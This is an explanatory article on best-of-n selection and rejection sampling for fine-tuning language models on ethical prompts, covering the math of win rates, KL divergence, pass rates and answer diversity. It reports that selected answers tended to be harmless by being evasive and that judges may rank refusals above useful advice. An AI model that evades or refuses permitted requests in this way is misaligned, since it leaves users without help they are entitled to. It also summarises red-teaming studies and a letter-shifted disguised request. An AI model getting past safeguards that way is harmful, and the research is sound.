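# Best-of-n selection and rejection sampling of a model's own answers to ethical and sensitive prompts

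## What it means to train a model on its own best answers

Best-of-n selection and rejection sampling are closely related ways to get better answers from a language model without writing them by hand. A developer asks the model the same question many times, scores the answers and keeps the good ones. The developer can give the kept answers directly to users, or train the model on them so that its later answers to similar questions resemble them more closely. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes this kind of training as a common component of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

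The method is easiest to understand when answers are clearly right or wrong, but many of the questions people ask assistants don't have answers like that. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to study the personal guidance people ask for. It has also built training data on guidance for newer models, though it acknowledges that how to define and measure good guidance from an AI is still an open question.

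### One question, sixteen answers

Suppose a user asks whether to report a close friend at work who has admitted in confidence to filing false expense reports and pocketing the money. The dilemma comes from Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (2024), which gives the two obvious options of telling the manager or staying loyal and keeping quiet.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so sixteen runs on this question give sixteen different answers. Suppose that in eleven of them the model advises going to the manager and adds a line or two about honesty. In three, it declines to give advice and refers the user to human resources. The other two answers are better. They cover how sure the user is, how much money is at stake and whether the user's own position is now at risk. They also suggest giving the friend a short deadline to own up, and end with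 a clear recommendation for what to do if he doesn't.

The model that writes these texts is the generator, and each text is a candidate. The judge scores or compares the candidates. It may be a person, a classifier, a language model with grading instructions, or a reward model. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can give any single answer a numerical score.

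Best-of-n means sampling n candidates for one prompt and keeping the one the judge ranks highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Given a prompt x, the generator independently samples y₁, …, yₙ, the judge gives each candidate y a score r(x, y), and the candidate yₖ with the highest score is kept. In the example, n is 16, and a competent judge keeps one of the two good answers.

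Rejection sampling, in the strict sense, means keeping every candidate that passes a test. If the test is "weighs both sides and makes a recommendation", both good answers survive here; on another prompt, nine might, or none. The name comes from computational statistics. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that statisticians who cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution sample from a simpler one and check whether each draw is permissible. The field uses the term loosely. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" for the whole procedure of selecting answers and then training on them, even when only the top answer per prompt is kept, and "best-of-N" for selection that leaves the model unchanged. Other teams use the two terms the other way round, so the term alone doesn't reliably show what a team did.

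The training step is fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small set of examples. The developer pairs the user's question x with the kept answer y* and makes that answer more likely by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce −log p(y* | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Training on one pair has very little effect on the model's answers to other questions, so developers use a large set of prompts and hope that the model learns what the kept answers have in common and applies it to questions outside the set. When the model being trained also wrote the answers, the procedure is a form of self-training.

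The measure of success is lift, which is how much better the trained model's typical answer is than the generator's, by a standard independent of the judge. In the example, the generator answers well 2 times in 16. If the trained model answers well 10 times in 16, the lift in the rate of good answers is 50 percentage points. The judge's scores can't be used to measure lift, because a model trained on the answers a judge scored highest tends to score higher with that judge even if its answers haven't improved.

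### Paying for every answer or paying once

A developer can use selection without training the model on the selected answers. The assistant then writes sixteen candidates for each incoming question, the judge ranks them, and the user sees the top-ranked one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. The developer can turn selection off at any time, because the model itself has not changed.

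The drawback of best-of-n, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOND*, is that generating n answers generally takes n times the computation of generating one. With n at 16, a service that receives a million questions a day has to produce sixteen million answers, and the judge has to score them all. If the developer instead samples 16 candidates for each of 10,000 prompts and fine-tunes on the winners, this takes 160,000 candidates and one training run, after which the model generates only one answer per question. BOND is a training method that aims to make a single sample match the quality of best-of-n.

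A model trained this way imitates selection, and it may imitate it poorly. During selection the judge reads each answer to the question at hand, but after training nothing checks an answer before the user sees it, unless the developer keeps a separate check in place. The quality of its answers therefore depends on how much of the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones the model has learned.

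### Questions without an answer key

A prompt is value-laden when a good answer depends partly on what matters and how much, so that people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the answer. The expenses case is value-laden because fairness and loyalty favour different answers. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe a study that asked people how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative for offences ranging from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report, regardless of the culprit or the crime. Two thoughtful judges who weigh fairness and loyalty differently could therefore rank the same sixteen candidates differently without either having misread anything.

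Selecting correct answers is easier in mathematics, where a program can compare the last line of each candidate with the answer key and discard those that don't match. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, contrasts mathematics and coding problems, which often have objectively correct answers, with moral dilemmas, which allow several defensible conclusions. For these dilemmas, the developer replaces the key with a reference standard, an independent judgment of quality used to check both the judge and the trained model.

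Such a standard can come from a vote. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses the majority verdict of its human annotators, but only as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". MoReBench instead uses 23,018 criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, and most concern the reasoning, such as which considerations an answer identifies and how it weighs them. To test whether the criteria favoured one verdict, the team had two groups of experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no statistically significant difference. Under this kind of standard, an answer that concludes "report him" and one that concludes "talk to him first" can both be good.

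Even this careful standard has been criticised. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed MoReBench and found that its sceptical conclusion about current models depends partly on how the experts worded their criteria and on what they omitted.

People disagree more about some parts of an answer than others. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators labeled 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.92 on which option would be better for the person in the story. It fell to 0.71 on whether that person played a good, bad or neutral role, which is closer to a moral verdict. The expenses question divides in much the same way. Nearly any reader can check whether an answer mentions the user's own exposure or invents a legal duty to report, but not whether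 an old friendship outweighs the employer's loss. A claim of lift on such a prompt is therefore only as reliable as the part of the standard it rests on, and it should come with a statement of whose standard that is.

### From board games to chatbots

The loop of selecting and imitating predates the chatbots that now use it. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) built a player for Hex, a board game whose rules settle who won. The player combined a slow tree search, which ran 10,000 simulations before each move, with a fast neural network that learned to predict the move the search would choose. The network then guided the search, making it stronger, and a new network trained on the stronger play. They called this expert iteration. In one preparatory experiment, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from,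 so its quick evaluation without lookahead matched the much slower search.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) drew on expert iteration for language models. It fine-tuned a model on its own written chains of reasoning, keeping only those whose final answers matched the answer key. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

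*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) applied selection to a task with no answer key. Anthropic researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on four kinds of assistant at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt with fourteen example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. In the third, which used selection, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, a reward model ranked them for harmlessness, and the attacker saw the top two. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards replies the reward model scores highly. The reward model was trained on the attackers' choices, as they saw two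 replies at every turn and marked the more harmful one.

The assistant with selection was the hardest to attack at every size. The RLHF assistant grew more resistant as it grew larger, and at 52 billion parameters the two had level harmlessness scores. Those scores are somewhat suspect because they came from the same reward model that selected the answers. The attackers' ratings of their own success are better evidence, and the assistant with selection also did better on those, but they are noisy. The team had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and when reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement on the five-point scale was low, with a kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Assistants in every condition gave some harmful replies.

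More important for the expenses question, Ganguli and colleagues write that the selected replies tended to be harmless by being evasive. This was their impression from reading the conversations, and they give no count. The evasiveness is striking because they knew that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, and had trained the reward model on helpfulness as well. Given the sixteen candidates about the dishonest friend, a reward model like this might well score one of the three refusals above both good answers.

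Anthropic's later work suggests that evasiveness came from the training target and could change with it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) found the same problem in the company's earlier RLHF models, which often met sensitive subjects with canned lines such as "I can't answer that". For the paper's comparisons, the company told crowdworkers to prefer a nuanced, thoughtful reply over an evasive one if both were about equally harmless. A newer model, trained on AI feedback, was virtually never evasive.

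*Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's chat models, describes training a model on its own best answers, which Ganguli and colleagues did not do. In each round, the developers sampled several answers per prompt from their latest model, used a reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned on those. Up to the fourth version of the chat model, this was their only method of training against the reward model. They sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its selected answers, so only the largest model was trained on its own answers. They also plotted the highest and median rewards among the samples, and interpreted the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answers.

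The practice is still in use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt, again using a reward model to choose among them. *STAR-S* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning about safety rules, using a moderation model that keeps a sample if it refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one. That test suits requests that call for a yes or a no, but in the expenses example it would reject only the three refusals and keep the eleven thin answers.

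### Rare answers and usual ones

Training a model on its own best answers works only if those answers differ from one another, and on moral questions they differ less than one might expect. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave each of its healthcare scenarios to 19 model configurations ten times. Depending on the question, the median model gave its own most common rating between 63% and 84% of the time. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models about everyday disputes and found that a model disagreed with its own earlier verdict in 4 to 13% of cases. These figures cover only verdicts on a fixed scale. Two answers with the same verdict can still differ a good deal in the considerations they include, so a judge has more to choose from than the percentages suggest.

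Anthony and colleagues saw two factors governing how fast their Hex player learned: how much better the search played than the current network, and how closely the next network matched the search. The same factors apply to a model that trains on its own best answers, except that a fallible judge now decides which answers are best. If a model sometimes gives good answers to a set of value-laden prompts, by some stated reference standard, but does so well under half the time, will fine-tuning it on the candidates a judge picked make it give good answers to new prompts of the same kind more than half the time?

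## How much selection can gain with a perfect judge

A perfect judge ranks one answer above another whenever the reference standard does. No real judge of ethical answers is that good, but assuming one shows the most that selection could gain from a given set of candidates. The same limit applies to one round of training that only imitates the selected answers, because a perfect imitator would do exactly as well as selection.

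### The odds against a new answer

One measure of the gain is how often the selected answer beats a single new answer from the same generator. For n = 4, the generator writes five answers to the question about the friend's expenses. The judge picks the best of the first four, and the fifth is the new answer. Because all five come from the same generator, each has a one-in-five chance of being the best. The new answer beats the judge's pick only when it is the best of the five, so the pick wins 80% of the time. In general, the win rate is n/(n+1), which is 94% at n = 16 and 98% at n = 64.

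Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can reach a win rate of at most n/(n+1), counting a tie as half a win. Ties lower the win rate. If all the candidates are equally good, every comparison is a tie, and the win rate stays at 50% however many answers the model generates.

Win rates suit moral questions because they require only an ordering of the answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that people's choices between pairs of answers don't determine the underlying scale, because any rescaling that preserves the order fits the same choices. A thoughtful reader may be sure that one answer about the friend is better than another without knowing how much better. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a best-of-16 answer could win 94% of its comparisons by only one useful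 sentence each time.

### The gain in quality

To put a size on the gain, assume that answers have numerical quality scores and that the generator's scores on a given prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each score in standard deviations from the generator's average. The chance that one answer scores below x is then Φ(x), the area under the curve to the left of x, and the chance that all n answers score below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, whose average is

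E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) includes code for evaluating this kind of integral numerically. A University of Washington table lists the average as 1.03 standard deviations at n = 4 and 1.77 at n = 16. The table stops short of n = 64, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 2.34.

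Suppose a panel marks answers to the expenses question out of 100, and the generator averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 4 then averages about 70, the best of 16 about 78 and the best of 64 about 83. On a prompt where the standard deviation is only 2 marks, the best of 16 gains 3.5 marks instead of nearly 18. The gain is the figure from the formula multiplied by the standard deviation, so selection gains little, even with a perfect judge, when the generator writes much the same answer every time.

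Returns diminish quickly. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations for 12 more answers, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.57 for 48 more. The five-answer argument explains part of this. After 16 draws, the next answer beats the current best only one time in 17, and after 64 draws, only one time in 65. When a new answer does beat the best, the margin is usually smaller, because the tail of the bell curve thins out so fast that scores far above the current best are very rare.

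The gains in standard deviations depend on treating marks as normally distributed, which is a convenient simplification. Real marks have a maximum, and a generator may write two or three distinct kinds of answer rather than a smooth range. The win rate doesn't depend on this simplification.

### How far selection moves the model

Selection makes some answers likelier and others less likely, and researchers measure the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the average of ln(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) over answers y drawn from the new distribution, where the ratio is how many times likelier selection has made each answer to prompt x. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a developer throws away the worse half of the answers, each remaining answer becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

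OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this number to measure how much optimisation has taken place. Developers usually want it to be small for a given gain in quality, because a model that stays close to its starting point has probably kept its other abilities.

The formula for best-of-n takes only a few steps. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that a given answer beats. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n at 16, the very best answers become 16 times likelier, and an answer of middling quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The logarithm of the multiplier is ln n + (n−1) ln u. Among the winning answers ln u averages −1/n, so the average logarithm is

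KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

| Candidates (n) | Win rate against a new answer | Average gain (standard deviations) | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 97% | 2.07 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 98% | 2.34 | 3.17 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far lower. In their simplest example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the judge scores 1 higher. After 16 draws a 1 is almost certain to have appeared, so selection has roughly doubled the probability of a 1 and can gain almost nothing more. The true divergence here can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing.

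The formula is accurate when each individual answer is very improbable and n is modest, so that the generator rarely writes the same answer twice. A long answer to a moral question is improbable enough, unlike "Paris" as the answer to a question about the capital of France. But the judge must also make fine distinctions when ranking the long answers. If it only sorts them into good and bad, the situation is closer to the example with 0 and 1, even if their wording varies widely.

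KL divergence also limits the gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the generator's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2σ²·KL), where σ is roughly the standard deviation of those scores. If σ is 1, the KL values in the table allow gains of at most 1.13 standard deviations at n = 4, 1.92 at n = 16 and 2.52 at n = 64. When scores are normally distributed, best-of-n achieves more than 90% of each limit. Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for win rates. By their formulas, best-of-4 moves the model 0.64 nats and wins 80% of comparisons, while the best possible method that moves it equally far would win 80.4%.

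So with a perfect judge, other ways of weighting the same generator's answers can do only slightly better than best-of-n at the same KL divergence from the generator. Increasing the divergence further takes many more samples, because it grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats, as its reinforcement learning runs typically did, would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

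### Answers that pass or fail

Often a developer cares only whether an answer is good enough. If a share p of the generator's answers to a prompt is good, one draw misses with probability 1−p and n independent draws all miss with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is good is therefore

1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

If the probability p that a single draw is good is 0.30, four draws contain at least one good answer 76% of the time. If p is 0.02, sixteen draws contain one only 28% of the time, and sixty-four draws contain one 73% of the time. In the expenses example, 2 of the 16 answers were good. If the generator's true rate is 0.125, a fresh set of sixteen would contain no good answer about 12% of the time.

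With a perfect judge, selection can turn an occasional success into a usual one. The selected answer is good more than half the time once n reaches 2 if p is 0.30, 6 if p is 0.125, and 35 if p is 0.02.

Best-of-n and rejection sampling differ when none of the n answers is good. Best-of-n still keeps the top candidate, so with p at 0.02 and n at 16 it would put a bad answer into the training set for 72% of prompts, even though the judge made no mistake. Rejection sampling drops those prompts, which keeps bad answers out of the training set but also removes the questions the model is least likely to answer well. A developer can instead keep sampling until an answer passes, which takes 1/p draws on average, or 50 when p is 0.02.

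The model can learn more from a stricter test. If p is now the share of answers that pass, keeping only those answers makes each of them 1/p times as likely, so Beirami and colleagues put the divergence at exactly ln(1/p). By the test's own standard, a kept answer beats a new one with probability 1 − p/2. If 90% of answers pass, the distribution moves by only 0.11 nats and the kept answers win 55% of comparisons, little better than chance.

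The two earlier tests for the answers about the friend differ in this way. Rejecting only the refusals moves the distribution by 0.21 nats and raises the share of really good answers from 12.5% to 15.4%. Requiring an answer to present both sides and a recommendation moves it by 2.08 nats and leaves only really good answers. A judge could apply either test without error, but training on everything except the refusals would mostly teach the model to keep writing thin answers.

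### Prompts that selection cannot help

The formulas so far apply to a single prompt, and applying them to an average over many prompts can mislead. Suppose the generator answers well 30% of the time across a set of prompts. If the rate is 30% on every prompt, the best of four answers is good on 76% of them. If the generator always answers well on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest, the best of n is good on 30% of them, however large n is. Selection gains nothing in that case because the candidates for any given prompt are either all good or all bad.

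Ordinary post-training seems to push models towards that second pattern. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pretrained models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require using software tools over several steps. It reports pass@1, the success rate of a single try, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. In one test, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had 128 tries at each task in a simulated online shop. The pretrained version solved 87.6% of the tasks on some tries but not all, and never solved the other 12.4%. The post-trained version solved 26.0% of the tasks on every try, 30.0% on some tries and 44.0% on none.

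The post-trained version was better on a single try, but with 128 tries the pretrained version solved more tasks. This matters because developers who select from an assistant's answers usually sample from a post-trained model. Moral advice is very different from shopping tasks, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for it. Still, the studies of repeated moral verdicts described earlier also found that models gave the same verdict most of the time. A developer should therefore measure p for each prompt before estimating any gain, and see how many prompts fall between the extremes.

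A high pass@k can also overstate the generator's ability. On a question with two possible verdicts, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly give the preferred one at least once in 50 tries. It is much less likely to produce by luck an answer that identifies the risks the user personally faces, weighs them sensibly and reaches a workable plan.

### Sharpening

A model may usually write the thin answer to the expenses question even if it writes the better one twice in sixteen tries and can tell that it is better. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Training a model on its own output cannot add information to it, but models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, so they may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. The paper uses "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model's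 probability towards the answers it rates highest, such as fine-tuning on those answers.

Huang and colleagues' theory rates an answer by the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A model that writes word by word can easily compute this for a finished answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be intractable. They prove that the number of samples needed for sharpening grows with the average of 1/π(y* | x), where y* is the model's top-rated answer to prompt x. They call this average coverage, and it plays the same role as 1/p in the pass/fail case. If the model writes its top-rated answer once in 50 tries on every prompt, coverage is 50. Under further assumptions, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this dependence, unlike filtering a fixed set of samples.

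The team sampled 50 answers from several models to each of a set of questions, mostly on mathematics and science, and kept the most probable answer. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Fine-tuning on the kept answers raised accuracy by 1.8% to 19.2%, relative to the original model choosing its most probable word at each step. These figures are favourable because the team fine-tuned only on four combinations where selection had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They still show that training can preserve some of the benefit of selection.

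The expenses example, a moral question, shows why the choice of rating matters. Eleven answers were thin, three were refusals and two were good. If we treat each kind as a single answer and sharpen by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, the model becomes more confident but its typical advice gets worse, because the thin answer rises from 69% to 90% and the good one falls from 12.5% to 3%.

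Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the general condition for this kind of sharpening, in which the developer raises probabilities to a power. Whether it improves true quality depends on the covariance between quality and the model's own rating, meaning whether answers with higher probability under the model also tend to be better. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, reach a related result for methods that make a model's answers fit together across many questions. They compare this process to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical practice of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they agree. By their account, such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the truth well. This condition is hard to meet on questions where people disagree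 about what is true.

An outside judge can supply information that the model's own probabilities lack. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics, rewarding either correct answers or answers that the original model found probable. With the reward for probable answers, one model's accuracy on a standard test peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, because the most probable answers tended to be very short. With the reward for correct answers, it reached 66.9% and stayed there. The advantage of rewarding correctness was larger on harder problems.

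Researchers still disagree about whether models trained with an outside reward can also discover new ways of answering. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds in controlled experiments that getting better at a strategy can matter less than selecting among strategies the model already has. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tracked short word sequences during training and found that models trained only on correct samples repeated the most sequences from earlier correct answers, while models trained only on incorrect samples produced the most new ones. New wording is only a rough sign of new reasoning, but fine-tuning on kept answers uses only the successes, so it is better classed as sharpening what the model can already do than as discovery.

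Coverage matters even more when the judge can err. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, in the worst case, a given amount of judging error lowers quality more when good answers are rarer among the generator's samples.

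## Choosing prompts and producing candidates

Judging errors do the most damage when good answers are rare. Suppose a judge passes every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. If 30% of the generator's answers to a prompt are good, 90% of the answers that pass are good. If only 2% of the generator's answers are good, that share falls to 29%. A developer can avoid much of this problem before judging starts by choosing prompts that the generator sometimes answers well and by changing how it produces answers to the others.

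### Sorting prompts by pass rate

A prompt's pass rate is the share of the generator's answers that meet the standard. The table shows, for different pass rates, how much selecting from 16 candidates helps with a perfect judge, and how far a developer could trust the answers passed by the slightly lax judge just described.

| Pass rate | Chance that 16 answers include a good one | Gain over a single answer (percentage points) | Good share of what the lax judge passes |
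|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 28% | 26 | 29% |
| 12.5% | 88% | 76 | 74% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 70 | 90% |
| 60% | nearly 100% | 40 | 97% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 5 | 99.7% |

The gain peaks at a pass rate of about 17% and falls to zero on prompts that the generator always or never answers well. *BaNEL* (2025) describes the extreme case in fields such as theorem proving and drug discovery, where a model may go through most of its training without a single success.

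A developer can sort the prompts with a small pilot, sampling perhaps 16 answers to each and checking them against the reference standard. If all 16 pass, the true pass rate is probably above 83%, so dropping the prompt loses at most 17 percentage points of gain. If none pass, the true rate could still be as high as 17%, where selection helps most. (Both figures are 95% confidence limits.) Prompts with no passes are therefore worth a second batch before dropping them. If another 64 answers also fail, the upper limit falls below 4%, and a different way of sampling is likely to help more than drawing more answers the same way.

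Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, use a similar two-stage scheme for best-of-n selection without training. They use a small first batch to estimate how the judge's scores vary on each prompt, then divide the remaining samples among the prompts. Drawing more answers to each hard prompt helps only up to a limit, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at roughly 64 to 256 candidates. Beyond that, the reward model's errors outweigh the benefit of having more candidates.

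The pass rate also depends on what the test requires. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on cases much like the expenses question, varying the crime, its severity and the witness's relationship to the culprit. When the question was "Is it right to report it in that situation?", every model's median rate of answering yes exceeded 0.9. A test that accepts any answer in favour of reporting would therefore pass nearly everything, while one that also requires the answer to take the friendship seriously might bring the prompt's pass rate into the useful middle range.

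### How alike the answers are

Useful candidates differ in substance, for example in the risks they identify, the people whose interests they consider and the plan they recommend. If sixteen candidates are all rewordings of "tell your manager, because honesty matters", the judge can choose only between tones and lengths, and the trained model learns a style.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

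That comparison exaggerates the sameness, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that even pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, with 20% to 32% of them exceeding 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

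Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of rarer comparisons. This is more promising for selection than complete uniformity, because a judge can pick out a rare idea if the generator produces it. However, much of the variety came from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

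Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds them, though from only about three people per prompt. Of 253 pairs of different models, 245 gave answers more alike than those of different people. Taking candidates from a second model may therefore add less variety than a developer expects. The Aya Expanse models, which their developers tuned to follow instructions in many languages, gave less varied answers than most, so tuning may be part of the cause.

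Studies of moral questions have found similar results. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models on utilitarian dilemmas and found a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements, despite random sampling. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found markedly similar moral profiles across the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families, although some models' preferences changed with the format of the question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations of six dilemmas by stage of moral reasoning. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 between dilemmas, and the paper concludes that models use the same rhetorical style whatever the problem. However, two explanations at the same stage can still raise different considerations.

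This sameness can leave a judge with no candidates that take certain positions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, most human participants gave a scarce treatment to the patient who had not contributed to their own illness, while the models overwhelmingly chose at random between the patients. A developer who wanted a model to argue the human majority's side well would find few candidates to keep, though that majority isn't necessarily right.

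### Temperature and rewording

The simplest way to vary answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each possible next word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three possible words have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% at T = 1, they have about 69%, 21% and 10% at T = 2. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to start an unusual line of thought, but it also makes odd words more likely throughout the answer, so the text eventually becomes incoherent.

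Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which limits the loss of quality by excluding words that are much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 61% of pairs of responses exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has no demonstrated benefit for diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other methods.

They tested rewording the request instead, with five alternative prompts for each of 12 metaphor topics. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. With the most effective rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, a change small enough to be due to chance. They didn't establish whether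 the answers were better.

Rewording a prompt may help more when it directs attention to a neglected consideration. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* gives an example in which someone's best friend is burgling a house. Asked whether it is right to report the friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered yes, and its explanation contained no words associated with loyalty. Asked whether people actually do report the friend, it answered no, and two-thirds of the moral words in its explanation concerned loyalty.

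For the expenses question, a developer could therefore vary the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The developer could ask for the strongest case for protecting the friendship in one version, an assessment of the user's own legal exposure in another, and a plan the user could carry out this week in a third. The judge could then compare answers that differ in substance, although it would still have to reject any that followed their instructions at the expense of everything else.

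### Guidance that disappears before training

The developer can remove those instructions from the training data. The generator receives the user's question x with guidance g, so each candidate y is sampled from π(y | g, x). The developer then deletes g and trains the model on the question and answer alone, reducing −log p(y | x). The model learns to give, without instructions, the kind of answer it previously gave only with them.

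Best-of-16 selection can make an answer at most 16 times more likely, because it only changes which of the generator's answers the developer keeps. Guidance has no such limit, because it changes what the generator writes. Suppose the generator gives a thorough answer to the expenses question once in a thousand tries. Sixteen samples without guidance would include a thorough answer less than 2% of the time. If a short list of things to consider raises the rate to 30%, sixteen samples will almost always include one, and the judge can choose among several.

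The guidance can't supply skill that the generator lacks, and it works best when it contains general standards. If it contains facts about the particular case, the kept answers will rely on information missing from the question, and training on them may teach the model to make things up. Anthropic has used guidance that it later removed to produce answers for honeypot scenarios, which are test situations that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. STaR similarly gives the model a hint after a failed attempt. Guided answers can also teach habits the developer didn't intend.

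### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a large-scale use of removed guidance for the company's o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training conversation, OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.

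A reward model that also has access to the policy scores these results, and OpenAI filters out the weak ones. It needs the policy because an answer can be fluent and cautious and still break the rule for that kind of request. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the system prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, chains of thought and answers. Because the chains of thought discuss the rules, the model learns the rules and how to apply them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model, again given the policy, scores new answers.

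In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a payment method that police can't trace, for use on a pornographic website, and disguises the request by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. The trained model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law and refuses, although the policy isn't in its context. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to label training data but doesn't teach the model the text of those principles.

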